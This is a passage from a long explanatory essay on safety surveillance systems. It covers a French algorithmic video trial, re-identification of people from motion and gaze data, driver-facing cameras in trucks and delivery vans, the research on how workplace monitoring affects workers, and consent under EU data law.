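A 2023 French law allowed a trial of algorithms that search live video for a fixed list of visible events, such as a person in a forbidden area, an abandoned object or a dangerously dense crowd. The law limited the trial to large events and the transport around them, and it excluded facial recognition. The software didn't estimate anyone's intentions, so its task was easier than the one New York's transit agency is considering.

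An official committee assessed the trial in the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The Paris transport operator RATP gave it these counts for the Olympic Games:

| Event | Alarms | Technically correct | Relevant to security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 |
| Dense crowd | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 |
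| Abandoned object | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 |

Three quarters of the alarms were technically correct, but only about one in 150 mattered. The software can correctly detect a maintenance worker on the tracks as a person in a forbidden area, but it can't distinguish him from an intruder. The national railway, SNCF, had the same problem with abandoned objects. Of its 270 alarms during the Games, 168 were wrong, 81 were for cleaning equipment, and 21 were worth checking. The software sometimes classified people who were sitting still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects.

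The Cannes film festival used a different company's software, which raised 37,194 alarms. Staff managed to process 25,639 of them, and none of those required an officer to go and look. Only one police officer was on duty at a time, and if the alarms arrived around the clock for the festival's twelve days, they averaged about two a minute.

The results improved with practice. Cannes chose its cameras more carefully and raised the alarm threshold for later events, and its staff found the system easier to manage. The committee called the operational benefit limited but real. The Olympics had so many police officers that they would probably have noticed most serious problems anyway, but RATP halved its response time after an alarm.

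A system that raises few alarms isn't necessarily accurate. RATP set the alarm threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that it received no such alarms during the Olympics. To find out what the software had missed, someone would have had to watch the same video and compare what they saw with the software's results, which operators rarely did. The French Senate concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it.

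### What a second check costs

Having a person or another test check each alarm before any penalty can catch many false alarms. Suppose every driver flagged by the 99.9% detector then took a separate test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The share of correct alarms would rise from 36% to 91%, and cars would restrict about 11 million sober drivers instead of 227 million. But the second test would also clear about 6 million drunk drivers whom the first had caught.

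To get there, sober drivers would have to take a test on 227 million trips that would otherwise not include one. For alcohol this may be acceptable, since a breath test is quick and reveals only the driver's alcohol level. It also measures something different from what a camera records, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

Checking is also fairly easy when the software looks for an object. ZeroEyes searches security video for guns and sends a screenshot of anything it finds to an employee, who decides whether the gun is real before alerting the police (KCUR, 2025). The camera has already taken the picture, so the person in it loses little more privacy when an employee looks at it. A realistic toy may fool the employee as well as the software. At a Christmas market in Cannes, the software raised a weapon alarm, and police officers went to the scene and found a blunt sword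 that someone had won at a funfair stall.

A screenshot can't show what someone intends, so a staff member deciding whether a violent story is a threat has to read it, and perhaps question the student and ask about their home life. OpenAI's reviewers likewise have to read the conversations its software flags. Checking someone's intention therefore usually takes more information than raising the original alarm, and most of the people whose information is collected have done nothing wrong.

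At airports, the second stage took an average of 13 minutes. Officers sent 247,630 passengers to it between 2006 and October 2010, according to the programme's records, for a total of about 54,000 hours of searches and questions. The second stage wasn't an independent check, because the officers who had found a passenger suspicious also carried it out. They kept looking for signs of stress during the search, and being searched probably makes many innocent people nervous.

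A second check also requires enough people to do it properly. The Lawrence schools superintendent apologised to staff who were overwhelmed after Gaggle was introduced, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district*. He and a school board member blamed insufficient training. In Cannes, nearly a third of the festival alarms went unprocessed. An operator who has dismissed thousands of false alarms may also dismiss the real one, and the French committee found that operators lost trust in the system when there were too many false alarms. Hiring more reviewers would reduce the backlog, but more people would be watching the footage or reading the students' messages.

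## What else do the recordings reveal, and who ends up using them?

A staff member who checks an alarm may notice unrelated details in the footage or messages. Software can extract more from the same recordings, such as who the person is or whether they might be ill. This kind of secondary inference can take little extra work. For example, an engineer can take a network trained to predict which bin a worker will reach for, replace the bin labels in its training data with workers' names or medical diagnoses, and retrain it to predict those instead.

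Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe this swap of labels in their review of 134 papers on movement data from virtual reality (VR) headsets and similar devices. Of the 62 papers that tried to extract private information, 49 tried to identify people. Only eight dealt with health, seven with mental or emotional states, and three with behaviour, intentions or preferences. The evidence is therefore much stronger for identity than for anything else. Headsets measure the head, hands and eyes from close up, so results from them may not carry over to a camera behind a steering wheel or above a workbench.

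### Recognising people by their movements

Nair, Guo and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments, described in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023). They analysed recordings of people playing Beat Saber, a VR game in which players slice approaching blocks with a virtual sword in each hand. Their software learned from five minutes of each player's head and hand movements, then had to identify each player among the whole group from new recordings.

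Two other teams used equipment closer to that in factories and cars. In *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* (2021), Moon, Kim and colleagues used data from depth cameras that tracked 25 body joints. In *TEMPEST* (2026), Musgrove, Powers and colleagues tried to recognise drivers from signals such as steering, braking and acceleration. For truck drivers, they also used heart rate from a wristband.

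| Experiment | People | Correct identifications | Random guessing | Difference between training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues, VR game | 55,541 | 94% | 0.002% | Separate sessions, nearly always on different days |
| Moon and colleagues, depth cameras | 40 | 80% | 2.5% | Different camera angles |
| Musgrove and colleagues, truck | 45 | 92% | 2.2% | Earlier and later parts of the same drive |
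| Musgrove and colleagues, car | 10 | 41% to 66% | 10% | Separate drives |

The software needed 100 seconds of movement to identify players in the VR game with 94% accuracy. With ten seconds it was right 73% of the time, and with two seconds 48%. Singling out one person among 55,541 takes as much information as about 16 yes-or-no answers. The eight most useful measurements, which mostly reflected height and arm length, supplied about 12 answers' worth, enough to tell apart roughly 4,000 people. The software got the rest mainly from how people moved.

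Nair and colleagues tested only one game, in which everyone reacts to the same kinds of blocks, but bench work can be just as repetitive. The software identified players with 100 or more recordings over 99.5% of the time, perhaps because practice makes people's movements more consistent. A worker who makes the same reach hundreds of times a shift may become recognisable for the same reason.

A less precise sensor might not prevent this. In *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* (2024), researchers added random errors to VR recordings, and their software still identified every person even when the errors had a standard deviation of two metres. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of measurements. Reducing the recordings from 30 to 10 frames a second also made almost no difference.

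The time between training and testing matters more. When Musgrove and colleagues shuffled all the data before splitting it into training and test sets, their software scored almost 100% for both the truck and the car. But this split could put one second of a drive in the training set and the next in the test set, so the software could recognise the traffic or the road instead of the driver. Under a stricter test, an older method fell from about 82% to 25% on the car data.

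People's movements also change. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study of VR users in which identification accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time. In another study it cites, software correctly recognised people across different games 78.5% of the time. Frizzo and colleagues want to use such identification for safety, for example to stop untrained workers from operating forklifts or industrial robots.

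Even weak identification may be enough in a private car, because the software only has to tell apart the few people who share it. The software may not need a camera either. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) describes one system that learned an owner's driving patterns from 33 minutes of data and averaged 88.4% accuracy. The European ban on identifying drivers through the distraction warning doesn't stop other software in the car from using the steering and brake signals to identify them.

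The depth-camera experiment is the closest match to factory conditions, although it didn't test whether the software would recognise the same people on another day. The assembly robot records only the right wrist, which would reveal less about height and build. Employers usually know who is at each bench anyway. Even if a factory removed the names from its movement logs, someone with the shift rota could probably put many of them back.

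### What eyes and voices add

A driver-facing camera films the face, which identifies most people more directly than their gaze does. Identification by gaze matters mainly if the system deletes the images but keeps a record of where the eyes pointed.

In *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024) used gaze recordings from 9,202 people wearing a VR headset. They used software to compare two 20-second samples and determine whether both came from the same person. The acceptance threshold was set so that the software would wrongly accept one impostor in 50,000. At that setting, the best version wrongly rejected 2.4% of genuine users, while a version that used only the line of sight of one eye rejected 99.2%.

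Much of the difference seems to come from the anatomy of the eye. The optical axis runs through the centres of the eyeball and the pupil, while the visual axis runs from the most sensitive part of the retina to whatever the person is looking at. The angle between them differs from person to person, but the headset can estimate it only after the wearer completes a short calibration.

Picking one person out of a large group was harder. Lohr and colleagues estimate that with about 148,000 candidates, the software would do no better than guessing. A car's camera sits further from the eyes, and drivers don't normally go through the same calibration, so gaze alone probably wouldn't identify a driver among thousands of strangers.

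Studies listed in *From Gaze to Data* (Abdrabou, Ozdel and colleagues, 2025) also connect gaze with preferences, neurological disorders, mental workload and expertise, including driving skill. These connections are often ambiguous. A long look at someone's face can mean attraction, dislike or confusion, and a pupil may widen because of an emotion or because the light has dimmed. To infer an interest, the software also needs a record of what the person was looking at, which a camera pointed only at the driver doesn't provide. Inferring driving skill is more realistic, since the camera records people while they drive.

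A secondary inference, such as one about a driver's health, can do harm even when it is wrong. Inferences about health face the same base-rate problem as alarms about drunk drivers. Suppose software caught 90% of drivers with a neurological disorder and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If one driver in 200 had the disorder, only about 4% of the drivers it flagged would have it. An employer or insurer who acted on those flags would mostly be penalising people who didn't have it.

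Software meant only to recognise people can pick up other traits too. It typically reduces each recording to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same person. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 such models by training simple classifiers to guess people's gender from the embeddings alone. The highest accuracy was 95% for voice (1,251 people), 78% for gaze (322 people) and 70% for walking (640 people). Random guessing would be right about half the time.

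How much leaks depends partly on the model's design, since another model reached only 58% on the same gaze recordings. A company that deletes its recordings but keeps the embeddings may still be able to learn more than people's identities.

The voice result might well hold in a car with a microphone for voice commands, but it would be harder to reproduce in a noisy factory. Most listeners would also guess gender from a voice anyway. Inferring age, illness or mood would be more intrusive, but Khan and colleagues didn't test whether voices reveal them. Voices change with age. Parkinson's disease often makes speech quieter and more monotonous, but so can tiredness. The evidence on mood is weaker still, since much of it comes from acted speech.

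### Trying to hide a decision

People who know they are being recorded might try to hide their intentions. In *Covert Embodied Choice*, Gordon, Curran and colleagues (2021) tested how well this works with 55 students and staff at an American university. Each participant wore a VR headset and saw two cards in their own hand and two on a table. They had ten seconds to decide which table card would complete a matching set, then three seconds to pick it up. Sensors recorded their gaze, head and arm movements, heart rate and skin conductance.

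Each participant played 44 rounds. After either 3 or 22 rounds, a message told them that an adversary would now track their behaviour and try to predict which card they would take. To succeed in a round, they now had to choose the right card and avoid prediction, and they earned a bonus for doing well. The researchers later trained software on data from about half the participants and tested it on the others. The software could use only data from the ten seconds before participants were allowed to pick up a card.

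The software predicted 92% of choices in the rounds before the warning. Once people tried to hide their choices, its accuracy fell to 73%. It rose to 80% when the software could also use three earlier rounds from the same person, so a short record of a person's behavior partly offset their effort to hide. Only one person in the test group avoided prediction more than half the time, although about 60% of participants thought they had influenced the predictions.

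Participants tried to hide their choices by holding still, moving at random or looking at the wrong card on purpose. Misdirection fails if it is consistent. If someone looks at the wrong card in nine rounds out of ten, software that has learned to reverse the signal will be right just as often. At least three people in the test group became more predictable after they started trying to hide their choices. Those who hid them best moved their heads and arms less and looked less at the card they were about to take.

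The participants might have become better at hiding their choices with practice, since they got no feedback until the end. The software had also learned from other people trying to hide the same kind of choice, an advantage that a real system might lack. On the other hand, Gordon and colleagues used standard methods with little tuning and expected more data to improve the predictions.

The experiment suggests that self-control is an unreliable way to opt out. Trying it could also be dangerous around safety systems. A driver who looks away from the road to confuse a camera is distracted, and a worker who disguises a reach makes the robot more likely to move into their path.

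### Where recordings have ended up

General Motors (GM) promoted its Smart Driver feature as a way for people to learn about their own driving. GM used Smart Driver and its OnStar service to collect cars' precise locations, as often as every three seconds, along with records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, GM sold such data to consumer reporting agencies without drivers' informed consent. Insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices and refuse cover. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a Chevrolet driver whose insurance had risen 21% found 640 trips listed in his file.

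GM ended Smart Driver in 2024. The FTC announced its case in January 2025 and finalised an order a year later. The order bars GM from giving location or driving-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' consent before collecting or sharing data from their cars, with exceptions such as emergencies. The data didn't come from a cabin camera, but insurers would probably be at least as interested in how often a driver looks at a phone as in how hard they brake.

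Tesla collected video from customers' cars to improve its self-driving software, and employees labelled what the clips showed. Reuters reported in 2023 that employees had also shared some of the clips for entertainment on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Former employees described a video of a naked man walking up to a car and another of a car hitting a child on a bicycle.

Tesla had told customers that camera recordings remained anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording was made. Reuters could not obtain the clips, so its report relies on former employees' accounts. Most of the incidents they described happened outside the cars, but staff with the same access to cabin video could see the people inside.

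Police have used recordings from driverless cars. In April 2025, 404 Media reported that the Los Angeles police had published video from a Waymo taxi while looking for a hit-and-run driver. The taxi's cameras film the street so the car can drive safely, but they also record people who never chose to ride in it.

Data from driver-facing cameras can also be useful after a crash. In the two Ford crashes of 2024, gaze data from the cars helped investigators find flaws in the driver monitoring. Reusing the data this way could benefit other drivers, but it could also be used as evidence against a driver in court.

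Some of the identification research also reused data collected for other purposes. Oak Ridge National Laboratory originally recorded the truck drivers to study how people behave during and after a cyberattack on their vehicle. Musgrove and colleagues used the recordings to recognise individual drivers. The Beat Saber players had uploaded their recordings to a public leaderboard so that others could check their scores. The privacy policy allowed data analysis, but many players probably didn't expect researchers to show that their movements could identify them.

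None of these cases involves an insurer buying cabin video or an employer using an assembly robot's sensor data against a worker. Some trucking companies watch video from the cab, but they install the cameras partly for that purpose. The risk that insurers will obtain gaze data or that employers will obtain robot data is therefore extrapolated from what companies have done with other kinds of recordings.

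### Would keeping the data in the device solve the problem?

Supporters of in-car monitoring can reply that most of these cases involved data leaving the device. GM could sell driving records because the cars sent them to the company, and Tesla's employees could share clips because the company had collected them. If the cars had kept the data in a closed loop, as the European rules require for the distraction warning, neither would have been possible.

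Keeping the data inside a car would protect it better from outsiders than from the manufacturer. Ibragimov and colleagues distinguish three groups who might misuse headset data: the company that controls the device, which has access to the original measurements; app developers and other users, who can receive a live stream; and others who may obtain stored recordings. Keeping the data in the car would shut out app developers and most people looking for stored recordings, although police or crash investigators might still get it from the car. The manufacturer would still control the software and could use an update to change what the car does with the data.

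A closed loop also has to cover the conclusions the software draws, not just the recordings. A car could analyse the video on board, delete every image and still send the company a weekly score for distracted driving, which might be all an insurer wanted.

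## What does constant monitoring do to workers?

An employer could use a weekly distraction score to decide which drivers get a bonus and which get a warning. Workers have more to lose from such a score than private motorists do, and they may be monitored every shift for years. Researchers have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s, mostly in call centres and laboratories. On average, it makes people slightly more stressed and doesn't noticeably improve their work. There is less evidence on safety monitoring in particular, but it is somewhat more favourable.

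### Slightly more stress, no better performance

Two meta-analyses have pooled the results of earlier studies. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 63 studies covering 70 separate groups of people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 groups totaling 17,512 people. Both express the effects as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that monitoring made no difference.

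| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 (34 groups, 8,194 people) | 0.19 (21 groups, 3,467 people) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (16 groups, 3,258 people) | −0.02 (11 groups, 3,044 people) |
| Performance | −0.01 (32 groups, 9,497 people) | 0.05 (37 groups, 6,304 people) |
| Rule-breaking | 0.09 (11 groups, 2,815 people) | Not reported |
| Feeling that monitoring invades privacy | Not reported | 0.34 (4 groups, 1,689 people) |

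The effect on stress is small. If an employer monitored half of a large workforce, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored workers had above-average stress, compared with 46% of the others. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect could seriously harm people who are monitored for many hours a day over much of their lives. That is plausible, but people might also get used to monitoring, which Ravid and colleagues list as a question for future research.

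Chance could explain both teams' results for overall performance. Ravid and colleagues found a slight improvement in how well people carried out their main tasks (0.11), but in the final version of their analysis, published in 2022, they found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

Monitored workers broke rules slightly more often, for example by browsing the internet at work or mistreating colleagues, even though employers often introduce monitoring to prevent such behaviour. Siegel and colleagues suggest that workers see monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate. But nearly all of this evidence comes from outside the laboratory, where employers may choose to monitor workplaces that already have problems.

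Laboratory experiments avoid that difficulty but leave out most of what makes a job stressful. In one, students folded as many paper planes as they could, and nobody's salary or career depended on the result. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.00 in laboratory studies and 0.16 in workplaces.

### Does safety monitoring have the same effects?

The performance results are little help in judging whether safety systems work, because most of the studies measured output or service quality, such as how many entries a clerk typed correctly. A camera that detects drowsiness isn't meant to make a driver deliver more. The stress results are more relevant, since a driver may worry about a camera whatever its purpose. But half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, before employers could easily track a worker's gaze or posture.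 The researchers also left out studies of monitoring whether hospital staff wash their hands, which is closer to a safety system than call-centre monitoring is.

Ravid and colleagues analysed monitoring for safety and administrative purposes as a separate category. Its correlation with task performance was 0.20, based on ten groups. Its correlation with stress was 0.16, close to the figure for monitoring in general, but this estimate came from only four groups with 538 people. The true correlation with stress could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.37. The category is also broad, and includes police body cameras and video that employers use to document how a job is done.

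A newer survey of 1,273 American workers, described in Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024), suggests that the purpose of monitoring makes a large difference. About two thirds reported being monitored electronically, including 82% of Black workers and 65% of white workers, a gap that reflects the kinds of jobs they do. Among monitored workers, monitoring for health and safety was not linked to injuries or to having to work too fast. But 57% of those who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring for discipline said they worked faster than was healthy or safe, compared with 14% of those who strongly disagreed.

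The survey recorded what workers believed about their employers' motives, and those beliefs may partly reflect how well their employers treat them in general. Workers who trust their boss are probably more likely to say that a camera is there for safety, and they may also have less stressful jobs.

Monitoring workers' productivity can make their work more dangerous. After adjustment for differences between workers and workplaces, 9.6% of people whose productivity was constantly monitored reported an injury in the past year, compared with 5.2% of those whose productivity was never monitored. Only about 7% of all respondents, roughly 90 people, had been injured, so the comparison rests on small numbers. Employers may also monitor output most closely in jobs that are already dangerous.

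The US Government Accountability Office has reviewed the monitoring of workers twice. Its 2024 report, *Digital Surveillance of Workers*, summarised 217 public comments sent to the White House. Its 2025 report, *Digital Surveillance*, drew on 122 studies and interviews with 11 organisations. Of the 36 studies that looked at physical health and safety, 13 found that monitoring can reduce the risk of injury and four found that it increased the risk. Several of the 13 tested whether sensors can detect fatigue in construction workers, which is only a first step towards preventing injuries.

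Eight studies that GAO describes found that constant surveillance harmed workers' mental health, while two found that people felt safer when their employer monitored for safety. GAO's interviewees also said that people who work alone in remote places may feel less anxious if the company can tell when they need help.

### Cameras facing truck drivers

Long-haul truck drivers often eat and sleep in their cabs, so a camera there can film part of their home life. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the research arm of the American Trucking Associations, asked 650 drivers with such cameras to rate them from 0 to 10. The average rating was 2.24, according to the Canadian Trucking Alliance's *ATRI Research Identifies Strategies for Improving Driver-Facing Camera Utilization*.

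The ratings varied with how the cameras recorded and how companies used the footage. Trucknews' *Truckers not fans of driver-facing cameras due to privacy concerns* reports that approval was 22% higher among drivers whose cameras saved video only around particular events than among those whose cameras recorded continuously. Approval was 87% higher where companies used the footage for training, coaching and accident prevention. Even there, approval was low. The average across all drivers was 2.24 out of 10, so drivers at these companies can't have averaged much more than 4.

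Private drivers seem far more willing to use similar technology. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a survey of 3,475 owners of cars with a camera that checks for distraction and drowsiness. About 87% said they kept it on for all or most of their trips. Drivers may leave a system on without liking it, so this figure can't be compared directly with the truckers' ratings. Still, Subaru owners can turn the system off, and they don't have a manager who might question them about signs of drowsiness.

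Workers may mind monitoring less once they are used to it. Together for Safer Roads' *Driver Attitudes Towards Vehicle Safety Technology* found that drivers with experience of in-cab cameras were much more willing to accept monitoring technology. Some of this difference could be because drivers who hated the cameras left for companies without them. The same publication warns that badly handled privacy concerns can drive good employees away.

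Drivers object to cameras that film both them and the road, but *Dual-Facing Dashcams Gain Traction in 2025 Safety Survey* (Lockridge, 2025) reports that these systems were among the fastest-growing safety technologies in American truck fleets in 2025.

### Can the footage clear drivers of blame?

Employers and camera vendors argue that monitoring also protects drivers. A truck driver who did nothing wrong may still be sued after a crash, and video can settle the matter. Trucking companies also have a strong financial motive. Fortune (2015) cites a federal estimate that a crash with injuries costs a company about $195,000 on average, and a fatal one more than $3.5 million.

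Legal and insurance experts surveyed by ATRI said that footage from driver-facing cameras, where it existed, cleared the driver in 52% of insurance claims and 49% of lawsuits, according to Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers*. These figures are estimates rather than counts of cases, but they suggest that the footage does benefit drivers.

Legal experts said that road-facing cameras helped clear the driver 63% of the time, Heavy Duty Trucking reports, which suggests that much of the legal protection cameras give truckers doesn't require filming them. A view of the road can show that another car swerved into the truck's lane. A driver-facing camera helps most when someone claims that the trucker was asleep or on the phone. But the experts called it a "double-edged sword", because the other side's lawyers can obtain the footage and search it for earlier lapses, which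 can hurt an innocent driver's case.

FreightWaves' *Smaller fleets resist dash cams despite their exoneration of drivers* reports that trucking companies and drivers with dashcams have lower legal costs and fewer insurance claims. This too mainly supports filming the road rather than the driver. Careful companies may also be more likely to buy cameras, which could explain some of the difference.

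The coaching and fatigue trials give some support to the claim that the cameras make drivers safer, although the trials measured risky driving and drowsiness, not injuries. ATRI is now comparing companies' safety records from before and after they installed driver-facing cameras. According to CDLLife's *Study to assess safety impacts of driver-facing cameras in commercial vehicles*, survey responses were due in July 2026, and the survey was for companies that had fully deployed the cameras. Companies that tried the cameras and gave them up would therefore be missing, which could make the cameras look more effective than they are.

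### When an alarm costs a driver money

In 2021, Amazon began putting cameras made by Netradyne into its delivery vans. The cameras film the road and the driver, and software picks out events such as distracted driving or running a stop sign. Most of the drivers work for small contractors, not for Amazon. Vice's technology site Motherboard reported that year that the events counted towards drivers' scores, and that drivers with poor scores could lose bonuses or other rewards.

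Drivers told Motherboard that the cameras had marked them down for checking a side mirror or for being too close to a car that had just cut them off. The software may correctly detect that a driver checking a mirror has looked away from the road ahead, but the driver is doing so to be careful. If each mirror check lowers a driver's score, drivers have a reason to check their mirrors less.

Amazon told Motherboard that in a trial covering more than two million miles, accidents fell by 48% and distracted driving by 45%. The accident figure is hard to interpret without the number of accidents. American drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, so a trial of this size would normally include only about four such crashes. Amazon may also have counted many minor scrapes, which would make the result more reliable but less relevant to serious injuries.

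Time pressure can undermine the safety purpose of in-van cameras. One researcher told GAO that monitoring tools can set delivery times that don't account for traffic or the driver's physical condition, and that drivers may take risks to meet them. Drivers could therefore feel pressure to speed even when another system in the van warns them not to.

Something similar seems to have happened when the United States required most long-distance truckers to record their working hours electronically. In *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller (2021) found that drivers broke the limits on working hours less often after the rule took effect. But crashes did not fall, and drivers at small companies committed more offences such as speeding, probably to make up for lost working time.

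Hazarika, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, interviewed 25 managers and then spoke to drivers. They found that drivers may avoid systems that seem intrusive or poorly suited to real driving, and that frequent alerts can make them stop paying attention. Drivers can also come to rely on the technology and become less vigilant. The interviews can't show how common these reactions are, and managers may not know about every workaround their drivers use.

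### Sensors on the factory and warehouse floor

In factories and warehouses, employers can use cameras or wearable sensors to track how workers bend, lift and reach. A sensor worn on the back measures how far the worker is leaning and can vibrate when the angle becomes harmful, so the worker can straighten up or change how they lift.

In *Reducing Postural Load in Order Picking through a Smart Workwear System Using Real-Time Vibrotactile Feedback* (2020), Carl Lind and colleagues tested clothing that vibrates in response to the wearer's posture on 15 order pickers at a manufacturing plant. The workers spent less time in harmful postures while the vibration was on, and some of the improvement in back posture remained after the researchers turned it off. Workers found the system comfortable and helpful for learning. The trial was too small and short to show whether the system prevented back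 injuries, but the result suggests that a short period of training might provide some of the benefit of permanent monitoring.

Employers could easily use the safety data to measure productivity. If a worker bends once for each box, a record of bends also shows how many boxes they lift per hour. The assembly robot's log of wrist measurements would likewise show how long a worker took over each connector and when they paused. An employer could use those times to set a faster target for everyone.

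Seven of the 11 organisations that GAO interviewed raised concerns about employers using monitoring tools for purposes they weren't designed for. Trade association representatives said most of the tools were built for safety and security, so they may measure productivity badly. If an employer used the posture sensor to measure productivity, a worker who stopped to help a colleague would record no lifts, and one who took the time to lift properly might look slow.

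Access to the data would let workers explain such gaps. One researcher gave GAO the example of a hotel housekeeper who can't finish a room because there are no clean towels. A supervisor in the building would hear the reason, but a housekeeper managed by software might just get a reprimand. A factory worker who saw the record before their manager acted on it could point out that a slow hour came from a batch of badly made connectors.

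Workers seem to want this kind of protection. Equitable Growth asked American workers about a law that would make employers disclose electronic monitoring and let workers correct data used in decisions such as firing. The question included arguments for and against the law, and 53% supported it while 15% opposed it. The respondents came from all kinds of jobs, so people who work beside robots may have different priorities.

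Purpose also affects whether people will wear a sensor. In *Employee Acceptance of Wearable Technology in the Workplace* (2019), Jesse Jacobs and colleagues surveyed more than a thousand employed adults and found that they were most willing to use wearables for safety. Those who had good experiences with wearables tended to have employers who involved them in choosing the device and explained what would happen to the data.

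### What makes monitoring less harmful?

Ravid and colleagues also pooled studies that compared one kind of monitoring with another. People had more positive attitudes when they had some control over how and when they were monitored (a correlation of 0.24) and when the employer was open about it (also 0.24). More invasive monitoring went with worse attitudes (−0.17) and, in the six groups where researchers measured it, worse performance (−0.22). These effects are larger than most of the effects of monitoring itself, so the way an employer monitors people may matter as much as the decision to monitor them.

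Control over monitoring can be quite simple in a truck. ATRI recommends that cameras switch off whenever the truck is parked and that drivers can tell when the cameras are recording. A driver who sleeps in the cab then keeps some privacy, and the company loses nothing it needs for road safety. ATRI (2024) also advises companies that don't want driver-facing cameras to set up and document safety procedures that make the cameras redundant.

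Limits on who sees the footage are harder to guarantee. In ATRI's *Highlighted Research*, drivers, lawyers and insurers all said that safety managers should be the main people with access. This would keep a dispatcher from checking whether a driver took a long lunch. But a safety manager may have the power to recommend dismissal, and the company can't promise to keep the footage out of a lawsuit.

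It is less clear whether employers should give workers feedback from the monitoring. In the studies that Siegel and colleagues analysed, monitoring correlated with stress at 0.27 when the system gave feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. Feedback was also associated with lower job satisfaction. However, all the groups without feedback were in laboratory studies, while nearly all those with feedback were in real workplaces, so the difference may come mostly from having a real job at stake.

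The content of the feedback probably matters too. Siegel and colleagues suggest that a count of completed work may not help people improve. The vibrating clothing alerted workers to a posture they could correct at once, and the truck drivers in the coaching trial could see on video what they had done wrong. Hazarika and colleagues found that video can make coaching conversations less about blame, because the driver and the manager no longer have to argue over what happened. But the manager could also use the video as evidence for firing the driver, so this effect depends on what drivers expect the manager to do with it.

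Workers may be able to influence these rules through a union. In the Equitable Growth survey, 85% of unionised workers reported monitoring, compared with 64% of other workers. But 65% of the unionised workers said the monitoring served to protect health and safety, compared with 37% of the others. Unions may have negotiated better uses of the technology, although union members may also work more often in industries where safety monitoring makes sense.

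Openness is the easiest of these changes to make, and vendors recommend it. Lockridge (2026) reports on a survey by Teletrac Navman, which sells fleet management technology, that suggests drivers respond better when companies explain how they will use the data. Ravid and colleagues also found that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more open, but only two of their studies tested whether openness affects stress, which was too few to analyse. Workers may therefore prefer an open system but find it just as stressful.

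## Can people refuse, and what does the law allow?

A company can fully explain a camera without letting people refuse it. Most people watched by safety systems have no real opportunity to consent, so under European law companies usually rely on another justification, such as a legal duty or their own interests. American employers often need no justification, although a few states require notice or a signature.

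### Why employees can seldom consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to have at least one of six legal bases for using personal data. One of these is consent, which is valid only if people give it freely. They must be able to say no, or change their minds later, without suffering for it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, considers consent at work unlikely to be freely given, because an employee whose boss asks to switch on a camera may agree out of fear of the consequences of refusing. The board allows exceptions, such as when a film crew wants to record in part of an office and anyone who would rather not appear gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building.

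If a worker refused to let a robot track their hands, or agreed and changed their mind a month later, the employer would have to find them an equally good job away from the robot, which a factory could rarely do.

Having employees sign consent forms doesn't solve the problem. In 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined PwC's Greek business services company €150,000 after it asked staff to consent to uses of their data that rested on other legal grounds. The form misled employees by suggesting they had a choice.

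A driverless car's cameras record whoever is nearby, and the car has no way to get pedestrians' permission before it films them. The board's guidance on video cameras states that walking into an area with a warning sign doesn't count as consent, because consent requires a clear act of agreement. A sign does tell passengers about the camera, but those who object can only find another way to travel. Unlike the buyer of a private car, relatives who borrow it didn't even choose the vehicle.

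### What replaces consent

Private companies often rely on "legitimate interest" instead. The company must have a real and lawful interest and need the data to serve it, and the rights of the people recorded must not outweigh that interest. People can object afterwards, though a pedestrian would first have to find out which company's car had filmed them. If they object, the company must stop processing their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

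The balancing can go against the company. In 2022 the Hungarian authority ruled against Budapest Bank, which had used software to analyse emotions in customers' calls. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* recounts that the authority ordered the bank to stop the analysis. The authority also found that the bank should have weighed its employees' interests separately, because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable.

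Under the GDPR, a company that uses biometric data to identify people needs a justification beyond legitimate interest, such as explicit consent, because the law treats this data as especially sensitive. A system that measures where a driver looks is therefore subject to less strict rules than one that also recognises the driver's face.

A legal duty can also replace consent. European carmakers have to install the distraction warning whether or not drivers consent, subject to the privacy clauses in the rule. But a duty to warn drivers doesn't justify everything a carmaker might do with the same camera, such as sending a distraction score to an insurer.

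EU countries can also let employers and unions settle the rules for employees' data by collective agreement. The EU's highest court held in December 2024 that these agreements must still meet the GDPR's basic requirements, including that the use of the data is necessary. A union therefore can't waive protections that an individual employee would otherwise have.

### The UPS contract

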